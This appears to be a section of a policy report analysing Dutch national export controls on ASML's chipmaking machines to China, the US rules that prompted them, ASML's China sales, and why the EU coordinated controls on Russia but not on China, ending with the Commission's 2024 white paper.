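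### What the minister told parliament

Liesje Schreinemacher, the Dutch minister for foreign trade, announced the coming controls in a letter to the lower house of parliament on 8 March 2023. In the letter, published as the Tweede Kamer's *Wapenexportbeleid* (2023), she wrote that technological developments and the geopolitical situation had made wider controls necessary for national and international security. She added that talks with "international partners" supported this conclusion. She did not mention the United States or China, and the only foreign country she named was Russia.

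Russia could veto a new entry on the Wassenaar Arrangement's control list. Schreinemacher said that the Netherlands would still propose one, since controls work best when all suppliers adopt them, but that agreement was unlikely. The government therefore planned a national list in parallel. It chose the technologies in what she called a "surgical" way, to avoid disrupting the supply of ordinary chips or putting Dutch companies at an unfair disadvantage.

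Her letter also set out three goals that guide Dutch licensing of chip technology:

- keeping Dutch goods out of unwanted uses, such as military use or weapons of mass destruction
- avoiding unwanted strategic dependencies in the long term
- preserving Dutch technological leadership

The last goal is closer to industrial policy than to the traditional purpose of export controls. It is also hard to justify under Article 9 of the Dual-Use Regulation, which allows national control lists only for reasons of public security or human rights.

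Schreinemacher wrote that the Dutch government had been in intensive contact with the Commission and other member states to explain the measure and win support for it. The government would notify them once the list was in place, and the other member states could then apply the Dutch controls to their own exporters under Article 10. She doubted that many would do so at once. Few countries have such equipment, and no member state had yet used Article 10. The Commission's formal role was to receive the notification and publish the list.

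### Why the list names no country

Derk Jan Eppink, an opposition member of parliament, asked the minister why her letter had not mentioned China. She replied that Dutch export control policy is "country-neutral" and that officials weigh the product, the end user and the destination of each sale. She argued that the risk can differ between transactions with the same country. When Eppink asked whether each licence would become a matter of international bargaining, she answered that officials would judge every application nationally and on its merits (Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Eppink over de levering van chipmachines aan China* (2023)).

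The Dutch government chose to require a licence to export listed machines to any destination outside the EU, so ASML needs one even for Taiwan or the United States. EU law did not require the Netherlands to treat all these destinations alike, and the Italian and German national lists both have entries for named countries. By covering every destination, the Netherlands avoided publicly singling out China, and it could still approve a sale to one Chinese factory and refuse a sale to another.

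### What the list covers

Schreinemacher signed the order on 23 June 2023. It appeared in the government gazette a week later and took effect on 1 September. The Staatscourant's *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023) contains the full list. An immersion machine needs a licence if it meets both of these conditions:

- It can print features of 45 nanometres or less.
- Its "dedicated chuck overlay" is 1.50 nanometres or less.

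The order calculates the smallest feature with the usual resolution formula and sets k, the factor for the quality of the process, at 0.25. For an immersion machine, the result is

0.25 × 193 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 36 nanometres

A machine without the water has a calculated resolution of 52 nanometres, so the 45-nanometre limit covers immersion machines but not the simpler kind. Annex I has the same limit but sets k at 0.35, which raises the immersion machine's calculated resolution to 50 nanometres and leaves it uncontrolled. The Dutch brought immersion machines under control largely by changing k.

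Overlay measures how accurately a machine can align a new pattern with one it has already printed on the wafer. It matters because a factory without EUV has to build up its finest layers from several exposures. If the second exposure is slightly off, the lines are unevenly spaced and the chip may fail. A limit on overlay therefore covers the immersion machines best suited to replacing EUV.

The limit of 1.50 nanometres covered ASML's NXT:2000i and all later immersion models. ASML's *Statement regarding additional export controls* (2023) shows that the company had guessed this in March, before it had seen a definition. The older NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i remained free of Dutch controls. ASML said these models worked well for customers making less advanced chips.

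The order also covered equipment for other steps in chipmaking:

- pellicles, the thin membranes that keep dust off the mask in an EUV machine, and the equipment to make them
- tools that deposit, one atomic layer at a time, the metal that sets the voltage at which a transistor switches
- tools that grow thin crystals of silicon or silicon-germanium at 685°C or below
- tools that fill gaps less than 25 nanometres wide with insulating material, without leaving holes

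Specially designed parts, software and technical know-how for the listed equipment need a licence too. The government expected 24 applications at the start and about 20 a year after that, from very few companies.

### The public security argument

The government relied on the public security ground in Article 9. In the explanatory note to the order, Schreinemacher argued that advanced chips can make a crucial contribution to high-grade weapons systems and weapons of mass destruction, so officials need to check who will use a machine, and for what, before it leaves the country. In Mayer Brown's (2023) translation, she concluded that uncontrolled exports have "implications for public security interests, including international peace and stability". She also mentioned other long-term effects on Dutch and allied security but did not specify them.

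She did not cite technological leadership as a reason for the order. She did not cite human rights either, although BIS had cited surveillance in its October 2022 rule. The military argument was legally safer because the Court of Justice had accepted in *Werner* that public security includes external security.

The Dutch government gave a further reason in *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023), saying that the country's "unique, leading position" in the industry gave it an extra responsibility. Schreinemacher used the same fact to explain why the order was proportionate. This position also helps explain why a national measure could be effective, because no other member state had a company that could sell China a comparable lithography machine.

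### Washington controls the older machines

The Dutch list was less than two months old when the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) went beyond it in October 2023. *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) removed the de minimis threshold for immersion machines with an overlay above 1.50 and up to 2.40 nanometres, if the buyer would use them to develop or make advanced chips. This range included the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. The change took effect on 17 November.

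In 2019, the 25% threshold for controlled American content had kept the EUV machine outside American jurisdiction. In 2023, any such content was enough to bring these less capable machines under it. BIS exempted machines shipped from a country that had put them on its own control list. Japan had already done so, so Nikon was exempt, but the Dutch list only covered machines up to 1.50 nanometres. In practice, the new rule therefore applied only to ASML.

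Dutch members of parliament asked what this meant for the country's sovereignty, and ASML struggled to keep up with separate licensing requirements in the two countries, according to XM's *Dutch government retakes export control over two ASML tools from US*. Companies had already told BIS that controls without allied support would encourage foreign manufacturers to redesign their products without American parts. BIS replied that its security concerns were too urgent to wait for Wassenaar, but it relaxed one of its 2022 rules, making it easier for Americans to work for companies headquartered in close allied countries.

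The effect on ASML was limited at first, because the American requirement depended on the buyer. ASML said the requirement applied to "a limited number of advanced production facilities". A Chinese factory making older chips could still buy an NXT:1980i without a licence from either government.

The Dutch government also became stricter with the machines on its own list. During 2023, ASML had a licence to ship its NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i models, which cost €80–90 million each, to China. It had told customers there not to expect licences from January 2024. Shortly before the end of 2023, the government partly revoked the licence, affecting a small number of customers, according to ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024). DutchNews.nl's *ASML says Dutch government partly withdrew export licence* (2024) cites a Bloomberg report that the government acted under American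 pressure. The 2023 order lets the minister withdraw a licence for reasons of foreign and security policy.

### The Netherlands takes the licences back

In September 2024 the Dutch government ended the double licensing by controlling the older machines itself. Reinette Klever, Schreinemacher's successor, added an entry for immersion machines with an overlay above 1.50 and up to 2.40 nanometres, the range BIS had singled out. The amendment, *Wijziging van de Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2024), appeared in the Staatscourant on 6 September and took effect the next day. BIS had updated its own rules on 5 September, so the two governments probably coordinated.

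Once the Netherlands put the machines on its own control list, the American exception applied. ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024) said that the company would now apply to the Dutch government instead of the American one for licenses to export the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. ASML called this a technical change and expected no financial effect.

The change was more than a transfer of paperwork, as the history of the NXT:1980i shows. This table gives the government whose control list required a licence when ASML wanted to ship one to China:

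| Date of shipment | To a factory making advanced chips | To a factory making only older chips |
|---|---|---|
| Before 17 November 2023 | Neither | Neither |
| 17 November 2023 to 6 September 2024 | United States | Neither |
| From 7 September 2024 | Netherlands | Netherlands |

The Dutch order does not distinguish between factories, so the last row covers sales that previously needed no licence. The government can approve these sales routinely, and Klever expected only nine extra applications at first and five a year afterwards. But it now has to decide on each one, and American officials can lobby it each time.

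The Dutch regained the right to decide individual cases, but they would find it difficult to return to the position of early 2023. The American rule for these machines still exists, and the exception applies only while the machines are on a control list in the exporting country. If the Netherlands removed the NXT:1980i from its list, ASML would again need an American licence to supply an advanced chip factory in China.

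### The American rule of December 2024 and the Dutch additions of 2025

Three months later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its reach over foreign toolmakers much further. *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) introduced an FDPR for chipmaking equipment, under which a single chip can bring a whole machine within American jurisdiction. It also removed the de minimis threshold for equipment containing certain American-made chips, as BIS had done for the older immersion machines in 2023. Almost any ASML machine would meet one of these tests, but BIS exempted the Netherlands and some other countries from the resulting licence requirement.

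ASML therefore depends on two American exemptions. The NXT:1980i is automatically exempt from the 2023 rule because it is on the Dutch list. The exemption from the 2024 rule, for more advanced equipment, depends on BIS keeping the Netherlands on an American list. The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2026, would extend American rules to companies in allied countries if those countries do not match US controls.

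The Netherlands added more equipment to its own list soon afterwards. Klever signed the order on 13 January 2025, six weeks after the American rule, and it took effect on 1 April. The Staatscourant's *Wijziging van de Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2025) includes these additions:

- inspection systems that can find defects of 21 nanometres or less on a patterned wafer
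- certain systems that measure overlay to within 0.5 nanometres
- more kinds of deposition equipment, and equipment for cleaning wafers
- software that optimises the patterns on DUV masks
- equipment that raises the output of a listed immersion machine by at least 1%

Several of these tools help a factory get more from the lithography machines it already has. For example, a chipmaker that exposes the same layer several times needs to measure whether the patterns line up, and mask software can correct for distortions in advance. Under the 1% rule, ASML needs a licence to supply faster equipment for an old machine, even one that left the Netherlands years ago.

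In April 2024 Fortune reported that the Biden administration wanted the Netherlands to order companies to stop servicing sensitive machines that Chinese companies had bought before the Dutch controls. The controls the Netherlands added in 2025 contain no general ban on maintenance, though Dutch companies need a licence to export specially designed parts for the listed machines.

Klever attributed the additions to the latest technical insights and did not mention the United States. But Prime Minister Dick Schoof said a week after the order appeared that the Biden administration had "pushed very hard" and that he expected the same from Donald Trump. He also said the Netherlands and the United States "are aligned" on China policy (Bloomberg's *Trump to Push Hard on ASML Export Controls, Dutch Premier Says* (2025)). The Netherlands revised its list again in November 2025, when the EU updated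 Annex I.

### What happened to ASML's sales

The controls stopped ASML from supplying EUV machines to China and, from 2024, largely ended sales of its best immersion machines there. At first, they did not reduce its overall business in China. ASML expected Chinese customers to account for almost half of its sales in the second half of 2023, according to ThePrint (2024). In the second quarter of 2024, China still provided 49% of its lithography machine revenue, according to TrendForce.

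Chinese companies had good reason to buy early. The Dutch government announced its controls in March 2023, applied them in September and let ASML ship some of the listed machines until the end of the year, which gave buyers almost ten months to take delivery. Later Dutch rules on new sales do not affect the machines that arrived in that time.

But the sales figures alone do not prove that Chinese companies were stockpiling. ASML had a waiting list of about two years in January 2023, so customers had probably ordered many of that autumn's machines before the Netherlands announced any controls. China's share of sales also rises when customers elsewhere buy less. In 2024, Chinese customers could no longer expect licences for the NXT:2000i and later models, so that year's sales to China were probably mostly older machines. ASML has said that its business in China mainly serves factories making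 less advanced chips.

ASML repeatedly told investors that the restrictions would not materially affect its results. This could mean that the government drew the list narrowly, as it had promised, or that Chinese factories bought older machines instead of the ones they could no longer get. Such a switch would be good for ASML but would partly defeat the purpose of the controls.

### Did the Dutch have to act alone?

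Critics of the bilateral route argue that it left the Netherlands, a country of 18 million people, to face the United States and China alone. American officials could concentrate their lobbying on one government, and when the Dutch did not control the older machines, BIS did so itself. The European Commission wrote in its 2024 white paper that the spread of national controls and other recent developments had "exposed Member States to geopolitical pressure".

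China could apply pressure too. On 3 July 2023, three days after the Dutch order appeared in the gazette, China adopted export controls on gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers need. Mayer Brown described the controls as potentially related to the Dutch measure, though China may well have been responding mainly to the United States. Either way, they also affected companies in member states that had no say over the Dutch list. One government's decision can therefore harm the others, which is a better argument for involving the rest of the EU than Dutch vulnerability alone.

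The usual explanation is that only the Netherlands could do what Washington wanted. Bromley and Brockmann point out that national governments decide whether to grant export licences, so the United States deals with individual member states as well as with the EU. The Commission could not have offered a control on immersion machines in January 2023. By its own account, the EU had no legal means to adopt uniform controls outside the multilateral regimes, except in very limited areas, and Russia could block decisions in those regimes.

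This explains why the Dutch government had to adopt the measure, but not why it had to negotiate without its European partners. The other member states could have agreed to support it publicly, or to respond jointly to any Chinese retaliation, without taking over any licensing decisions. Schreinemacher sought European backing but insisted that the Netherlands would decide on each licence application itself. She described these efforts to parliament almost six weeks after the talks in Washington had ended.

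## Why did the two cases turn out differently?

The EU joined the United States in controlling exports to Russia mainly because all 27 member governments saw the invasion of Ukraine as a threat to Europe. They have never agreed on China in that way. Washington could also manage without their agreement, because few countries build advanced chipmaking machines. Officials and analysts also point to the purpose of the American controls, the size of Europe's trade with China, gaps in EU law and the fear of Chinese retaliation. Each had some influence, but none explains both cases on its own.

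### How Europeans see the two threats

Russia attacked a country that borders four EU member states, and a month later Kendler said the coalition was responding to "a shared horror". No event involving China has provoked a similar reaction in Europe. SWP, a foreign policy institute in Berlin, wrote in early 2023 that EU policymakers hesitated to apply technology controls beyond the "exceptional" case of Russia.

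Americans and Europeans also assess China differently. US intelligence regards it as a "near-peer" strategic threat, according to CEPA's *Export Controls the Keys to Forging a Transatlantic Tech Shield*. *Disengagement from China*, a comparison of US and EU policies, finds European countries reluctant to assess China as they assess Russia. ECFR's *The Power of Control* (2023) noted that the EU had no firm China policy to guide its export controls, and Calcara's *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* (2026) still found no unified EU position.

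For example, the United States put the Chinese telecoms company Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019. In August 2020 it also barred foreign factories that use American equipment from making chips for Huawei. Yet SWP reported that Huawei was still building much of Germany's 5G network in early 2023.

The EU's record on Russia also supports this explanation. The Council already had the legal power to ban nearly all dual-use exports to Russia in 2014, but it imposed the ban only after the full-scale invasion had increased the threat.

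The Netherlands is the main evidence that a government can restrict sales to China without a war. It withheld a licence for an EUV machine in 2019 and adopted its own control list in 2023. Japan adopted similar controls. Evidently, convincing intelligence or strong American pressure can be enough. But persuading the EU's 27 governments is harder, since most have no chipmaking machines to sell and hear much less from Washington on the subject.

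China now supplies most of the high-priority goods that Russia imports. So far the EU has responded by sanctioning particular traders, and has not treated this trade as a reason to restrict China's own chip industry.

### Security or market share?

The controls on Russia were meant to deprive an army at war of parts, an aim European governments could easily support. American aims for China were broader. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that the United States should keep "as large a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as chips. Bromley and Brockmann note that the US government officially lists continued "strategic technology leadership" among the objectives of its export controls. China has long maintained that the real purpose of the controls is American economic and technological superiority.

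Some Europeans suspect that the US controls on China have commercial motives. Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, complained that Washington favoured American toolmakers, according to The Diplomat's *Why Europe Struggles With US Export Controls on China* (2022). Some European companies also felt that the US Bureau of Industry and Security had granted licences to their American competitors more readily. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Can the EU hold back the great tech decoupling* suggests that another motive is to protect Western chipmakers. Chinese factories that cannot make advanced chips instead produce large numbers of cheap, older ones, which could put Western chipmakers out of business. Wider controls on materials and equipment would help protect them.

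Washington's critics have had better evidence since 2025, when the Trump administration reportedly let Nvidia sell the H20 in China in return for 15% of the proceeds. It later set a fee of 25% for the H200. Calcara argues that national security, industrial policy and dealmaking now place conflicting demands on American export controls. European leaders worry that any part of the policy could change in a deal between Washington and Beijing. But these fees came almost three years after the EU and US diverged on China, so they cannot explain the original split.

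The commercial explanation is weaker for 2022 than it looks. According to SWP, the American rules cost US toolmakers billions of dollars in sales. ASML, meanwhile, could still sell immersion machines to the same customers. Even the earlier block on EUV sales had some benefit for ASML because, as The Diplomat notes, a factory without EUV needs more DUV machines for the same output.

The aims of the two sets of controls also overlap. Biden said the measures against Russia would "degrade their aerospace industry" and damage Putin's long-term ambitions. The EU banned exports of oil refining equipment, which affects Russia's economy more than its missiles. The Dutch government lists technological leadership among its licensing goals. So European governments do not object to economic aims in themselves. Doubts about American motives probably gave reluctant governments a respectable argument, but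 they also had other reasons for their reluctance.

### What Europe stood to lose

Measured by either exports or imports, Europe had far more to lose in a trade conflict with China than in one with Russia. In 2021, the last full year before the invasion, the EU exported about €90 billion of goods to Russia and about €220 billion to China. It imported about €160 billion from Russia, much of it fuel, and about €470 billion from China.

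Chip controls would directly affect only a small part of this trade, but companies fear wider damage. SWP cites a survey in which 45% of American firms in China said they had lost sales because customers worried that Washington would cut off critical components. A German machine builder could lose orders in the same way, even if its own products needed no licence.

The sanctions on Russia also made European companies more protective of their business in China. They had lost Russian customers and were paying more for energy, and they pressed their governments not to put another market at risk. Germany in particular tried to combine close ties to Washington with openness to Chinese trade.

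European Commission licensing data cover trade that is already subject to export controls. In 2024, China accounted for 25% of the value of individual and general authorisations, and the United States for 21%. Equipment for making and testing chips accounted for 9%.

The 9% is weak evidence about exports to China, because most of the chipmaking equipment it includes, worth about €3.2 billion, left the EU under general authorisations. Unlike an individual licence, which covers one exporter and one foreign customer, a general authorisation lets any exporter that meets its conditions ship certain goods to certain countries. The one that accounts for nearly all the value covers ten partners, including the United States and Japan, but not China, so the equipment went mainly to friendly countries.

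The 25% also leaves out global licences, which can each cover several products and countries, often with an estimated or open-ended value. These licences were worth €36.5 billion in 2024, or 47% of the €77.6 billion that member states authorised. For each country and type of product, the Commission publishes only the number of global licences, not their value.

China's share of all authorised trade could therefore be anywhere from about 12% to 59%. The lower figure assumes that no goods went to China under global licences, and counts only the €9.6 billion in individual licences. The higher figure assumes that all goods under global licences went to China. Neither assumption is realistic, but the published data do not allow a much better estimate.

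Licensing data also exclude goods that need no licence. ASML's *Annual Report 2025* lists total sales of €28.3 billion for 2024, and Caixin Global's *ASML Expects China Revenue Drop Following Backlog-Fueled Surge* (2026) gives China's share as 36%. That is about €10 billion, slightly more than the total value of the individual licences that the 27 member states granted for China that year. Many of ASML's older machines needed no Dutch licence until September 2024, and its simplest ones still needed none after that.

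### How much does ASML depend on China?

Published figures for China's share of ASML's sales vary widely because they cover different periods and different kinds of sales. Some include all sales, with servicing and upgrades, while others include only machines, which ASML calls systems.

| Period | Share of all sales | Share of system sales |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 36% | 41% |
| 2025 | 27% | 33% |
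| 2026 (ASML's forecast in January) | About 20% | – |

The 27% is from CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*, the 33% and the forecast are from TrendForce, and the 41% is from Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects USD71 billion in revenue by 2030*.

The two figures for 2025 are compatible because they are shares of different totals. China accounted for 33% of ASML's €24.5 billion in system sales, or about €8.1 billion, and 27% of its €32.7 billion in total sales, or about €8.8 billion. The difference of roughly €0.7 billion is probably what Chinese customers paid for servicing and upgrades.

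Measured the same way in both years, China's share of revenue fell by eight or nine percentage points between 2024 and 2025. Caixin Global's figures of 36% for 2024 and 33% for 2025 show a smaller decline because the first is a share of all sales and the second is a share of system sales.

Quarterly figures are an even less reliable guide to dependence. China's share rose from 27% in the second quarter of 2025 to 42% in the third, according to the Taipei Times (2025), a change that a few large deliveries can produce.

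ASML's dependence on China is declining, partly because other customers are buying more. In October 2026 the company reported record quarterly sales of €11.7 billion and warned that it could not keep up with AI demand (Euronews, *ASML posts record sales and warns it can’t keep up with AI demand*, 2026). A company with more orders than it can fill loses less when a government blocks a sale. Even so, 20% of ASML's expected 2026 sales would be around €7 billion, a large loss for one company.

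Cost does not easily explain why the Netherlands, which had the most to lose from controls on lithography machines, was the member state that adopted them. Member states with no such industry could have supported a joint control at almost no direct cost, yet none promoted one. The EU also accepted heavy costs over Russia. Cost seems to have affected the scope of the controls more than the decision to adopt them. The Dutch chose a narrow list, and in 2022 the allies initially spared the trade in Russian fuel.

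### Could EU law have delivered a joint control?

The European Commission has made the fullest version of the legal argument, which is that the EU could use sanctions to bind all 27 member states quickly but had no quick way to adopt common dual-use controls that the multilateral regimes had not agreed on. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority* also finds the regimes too slow and inflexible for targeted controls like those the United States has imposed on China.

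The EU also has no counterpart to BIS, so American officials who wanted an EU-wide control on immersion machines had no single European agency to negotiate with.

But the EU could have imposed sanctions on China as well. Sanctions require all 27 member states to agree, and no government seems to have sought that agreement for a ban on chipmaking equipment. The unanimity requirement does not explain why they did not agree.

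Besides the United States, 11 members of the Russia coalition are outside the EU. If EU law had been the main obstacle, countries such as Canada, Norway and South Korea would probably have joined the January 2023 understanding on chipmaking equipment, but of the 11, only Japan did. This suggests that the explanation lies partly outside EU law, although the evidence is imperfect because most of the others had little relevant equipment to control.

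The gap in EU law is also partly a choice. Bromley and Brockmann report that many member states want the regimes to remain the basis of the common list and oppose a bigger role for the Commission. If governments do not want the EU to have a faster procedure, the lack of one is as much a result of their disagreement as a cause of it.

EU law kept the EU from quickly adopting common controls on China except through sanctions, but it left the Netherlands free to act, and Washington took advantage of this. In 2023, the Netherlands and Japan both applied controls beyond those agreed at Wassenaar. Some accounts therefore overstate the legal constraint, including CSIS, which writes that the two governments cannot apply such controls.

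### Which governments Washington needed

Russia could buy bearings, diesel engines and ordinary processors from dozens of countries, and it bought little from the United States. Each exporting country that joined the controls made them more effective, so Washington wanted all 27 EU member states. The Council could bring them in with one decision.

The market for advanced chipmaking machines is much more concentrated. The United States supplies 42% of the world's chipmaking equipment, according to SWP, and most of the remaining critical tools come from a few allies. For lithography, agreement from the Netherlands and Japan was enough. Negotiating with the EU would have involved 26 more governments that had little to contribute and many reasons to object.

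Washington also had a commercial reason to seek those two agreements. In 1999 it imposed stricter controls on satellites than other countries did, and over the next decade the American share of the market fell from 73% to 25%. American toolmakers feared a similar loss if their foreign competitors could keep selling to China.

The United States had more leverage over ASML than over most European exporters. ASML owns Cymer and also relies on American software, according to Just Security, an American law and policy site. Without the Finnish government's help, the United States would have found it much harder to restrict exports by a Finnish truck-engine maker that used no American parts or tools.

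This explanation fits the Dutch case well. The Netherlands wanted as little attention as possible, and negotiations are easier to keep quiet among three governments than among 29. According to Institut Montaigne, a French think tank, all the leaks about the negotiations came from the American side.

However, the concentration of suppliers explains only why Washington did not need a joint control with the EU, which could still have wanted one for its own reasons. Both sides criticised civil-military fusion in the 2021 TTC statement, which shows that they once thought China worth discussing together. Bromley and Brockmann find that the subject then became less visible at TTC meetings, while the more substantive work moved to talks with individual member states. By 2023, the TTC statement was partly a response to Beijing's complaint that export controls served economic ends.

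The bargaining could also change as Washington seeks controls on the parts inside ASML's machines. Calcara reports that Washington tried to persuade European governments to control chemicals from BASF and components for the machines, which would affect the German manufacturers Zeiss and Trumpf. Germany would then matter as much as the Netherlands. Washington has more reason to deal with the EU as a whole when it needs more member states to cooperate.

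### Fear of retaliation

China makes or processes many materials that European factories cannot easily buy elsewhere, and it can impose its own export controls on them. In 2023 it introduced controls on gallium and germanium, and later that year it added graphite, which battery makers use.

China did more damage in 2025 by restricting exports of rare earths, metals used in strong magnets for cars, wind turbines and weapons. In September, the United States announced a rule that would extend its restrictions to any company in which a listed organisation held a majority stake. China responded with severe export limits on rare earths that affected many countries, including EU member states. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea in October, each side suspended its measure for a year.

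European governments had reason to fear that China would treat them more harshly than it treated the United States. SWP observed in early 2023 that Beijing had not substantially retaliated against American export controls, but might do so against smaller countries that copied them. When Canada arrested Huawei's finance chief on an American warrant, China arrested two Canadians and took no comparable action against the United States. China has since also retaliated in a dispute over the Dutch chipmaker Nexperia.

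The order of events weakens this explanation. In October 2022, when the EU adopted no counterpart to the American chip rules, China had not yet restricted any of these materials in response, so governments could only fear retaliation. The Dutch government had the same fear and went ahead with controls anyway.

Russia could retaliate as well. It cut gas deliveries to several member states in 2022, which did more immediate harm than China's controls on gallium, but the EU kept adding sanctions. The threat of retaliation therefore does not always deter European governments, and it deters them more when they are unsure that the restriction is worthwhile.

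Staying out of the American controls has not protected Europe from Chinese retaliation. China restricted rare earth exports in 2025 in response to an American rule, and European manufacturers suffered from a dispute their governments had not started.

The risk of retaliation can even be an argument for a joint control. The European Commission says that coordination would help counter threats against individual member states. The EU already shares some of the consequences of national decisions. If China challenged the Dutch controls at the World Trade Organization, the Commission would have to defend them. If China used economic pressure to make the Netherlands drop them, the EU could respond under its Anti-Coercion Instrument, a law that allows joint countermeasures. But a joint control would also make Poland or Portugal, neither of which makes the machines, a more obvious target for retaliation.

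### What a joint China control would have required

A Chinese attack on Taiwan would be the closest parallel to February 2022. The EU could then use sanctions to restrict technology exports, and governments that now hesitate would find a veto much harder to defend. They would still have more trade at stake than they did with Russia, so agreement would not be certain.

Controls agreed only after an attack would also come late. Controls on components can hurt an army during a war because it has to replace the missiles it uses. Controls on chipmaking machines take years to have their full effect, and China would still have the machines it bought before the attack. To slow China's chip industry in time, the EU would have to agree on controls before the kind of crisis that made agreement on Russia possible.

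Without a crisis, the EU and the United States could have coordinated controls on China in 2022 only if the member states had agreed which Chinese capabilities endangered them and had a procedure for turning that view into a list. Washington would also have had to negotiate the list with them before publishing its own, and keep to it afterwards. SWP suggested that the EU could work with Japan and South Korea on rules to stop the United States from deciding alone what to control. Such rules might have eased suspicion about American motives, but Washington would have had a slower process and probably a shorter list.

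A faster legal procedure would not have been enough by itself. Even if the Commission had been able to propose the Dutch thresholds for the whole EU in early 2023, the other governments would have had to risk Chinese retaliation over a rule that, for lithography, concerned one company in one country. The Netherlands would have had to let them help decide what ASML could sell. Neither side had a strong reason to agree while a Dutch list could achieve most of the same result.

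A different market might have mattered more. If companies in a dozen member states had made competing immersion lithography machines, an agreement with the Dutch government would have achieved very little, and the United States would have had to persuade the EU as a whole. It might have failed, since more countries would have had sales to lose. But the two sides would at least have had to negotiate about China as they did about Russia.

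| | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Invasion of a neighbouring country | Long-term rivalry, no single event |
| Main American aim | Weaken the armed forces and the industries behind them | Limit military use of advanced chips and keep a technological lead |
| EU goods exports in 2021 | About €90 billion | About €220 billion |
| Route used in the EU | Unanimous sanctions | National lists |
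| Partners Washington needed | As many exporting countries as possible | For lithography, the Netherlands and Japan |
| Main means of retaliation | Gas | Gallium, germanium, graphite and rare earths |
| Result | Closely matching controls in 39 countries | No joint EU–US controls |

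## What did the Commission's 2024 white paper propose, and what came of it?

On 24 January 2024 the Commission published a white paper with four proposals for making export controls more uniform across the EU. The most important one succeeded, and since November 2025 exporters in every member state have needed a licence for quantum computers, some chipmaking tools and other goods that Russia had kept off the Wassenaar list. The member states weakened the proposals for a senior political forum and for advance notice of national control lists. The fourth proposal was an early review of the Dual-Use Regulation, which began more than a year late.

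A white paper presents ideas for discussion and does not change the law. The 2024 paper followed the economic security strategy of June 2023, in which the Commission called for faster and more coordinated EU action on dual-use exports.

### Russia's veto

Russia belongs to all the multilateral regimes except the Australia Group, and it can veto decisions on their rules, membership and control lists. The European Commission wrote that Russia had reportedly blocked important controls on emerging technologies at Wassenaar, citing Wolf's testimony to the US Senate and think-tank papers. The EU has no seat of its own at Wassenaar, where member states take part individually, which may explain the cautious wording.

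By September 2025 the Commission no longer hedged about Russia's role. It wrote in the explanatory memorandum to its *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 8.9.2025* (2025) that the regimes had made few changes in 2024 because of Russia's behaviour since the invasion. Blocking changes does Russia little harm, since Western countries already refuse to sell it most of these goods.

The regimes still agree on some changes. Wassenaar adopted some in 2023, 2024 and 2025, although Helder (2025), in *EU Updates Dual-Use Export Control List*, writes that Russia has "consistently vetoed" additions to its list since 2022. The EU's 2024 update, which carried over the previous year's decisions from all four regimes, added nuclear equipment, toxins, chemical precursors and noise reduction equipment. The items the regimes failed to agree on were mostly newer ones, such as quantum computers and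 advanced chipmaking tools.

An item that Russia vetoed at Wassenaar also stayed off Annex I. Apart from new legislation, the EU's only way around this was a provision of the Dual-Use Regulation on cyber-surveillance tools. That provision requires coordinated action by all the member states, and the Commission called it untested.

### Four flaws in the national route

Governments that did not want to wait adopted national lists. On 31 May 2023, Spain published controls on quantum computing, additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing) and other emerging technologies. The Netherlands followed on 23 June with its list of chipmaking equipment, and Lithuania on 28 June with export bans meant to limit other countries' ability to wage war on Ukraine. Finland began consulting on its own list that November. According to Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list*, seven member states eventually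 adopted lists covering emerging technologies, and these lists can differ in wording, legal form and coverage.

The Commission did not object to the controls themselves. It worried about a patchwork, and it found four flaws in Articles 9 and 10, which let a government adopt its own list and let other governments apply it:

- A government can adopt a list without consulting anyone, even though the list may affect supply chains in other member states or provoke retaliation against them.
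- It cannot find out which other governments are applying its list, or which exports they have approved.
- Some governments have no power under national law to adopt such a control, or to publish one. They have to write to exporters individually, so nobody can look up which controls apply where.
- Goods can leave the EU through a member state that does not control them.

The Commission illustrated the last flaw with a hypothetical example. Suppose that in 2024 a Chinese laboratory with no known military links wants to buy a quantum computer from a Spanish company, and the computer is on Spain's national list. Spanish officials worry about where it will end up and refuse a licence. The company then sells the computer to a dealer in Portugal. It needs no licence for this sale because goods move freely inside the EU. Portugal has no national list, so the dealer can legally ship the computer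 to China. Portuguese officials could stop the shipment by telling the dealer that it needs a licence, but only if they heard about the sale first.

The Commission's example leaves out Article 11, which allowed Spain to require a licence for the journey to Portugal. But Spain did not report using that option even in 2026.

The Commission also expected that, because of such detours, companies in countries with controls would lose business to competitors elsewhere in the EU, and some governments would avoid adopting controls because they feared losing the trade.

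### One government at a time

The Commission also complained that the EU had no common voice on export controls. Member states do not coordinate their positions before the multilateral export control regimes meet. Eight member states do not belong to the Missile Technology Control Regime, and one of them, Cyprus, is also outside the Wassenaar Arrangement. These eight have to apply controls they had no vote on.

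According to the Commission, this leaves countries with sought-after technology under pressure both from allies, who ask them to match controls based on the allies' own security assessments, and from the countries those controls would affect, which threaten retaliation. The Commission gave no example, but the description fits the Netherlands. The Commission argued that if member states acted together, the size of the EU's market would strengthen their negotiating position and their controls would reflect "a European assessment of risks".

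The white paper treated the United States as part of the problem. In a box on countries that had acted outside the regimes, it listed the American chip rules of 2022 and 2023 alongside Japan's controls on chipmaking equipment and China's on gallium and germanium. It warned that controls with effects beyond a country's borders could limit what European companies can export, even if the country had good security reasons for them.

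The Commission used the sanctions on Russia as its positive example, concluding that export controls could be effective "if delivered swiftly, uniformly and in coordination with international partners". It also cited better information-sharing between national authorities, which tell one another about the licences they refuse for ordinary dual-use goods and, for Russia, had begun to share the licences they granted as well.

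The lesson is of limited use in other cases, because a better procedure for dual-use goods cannot produce the kind of agreement that the 27 EU governments had already reached on Russia.

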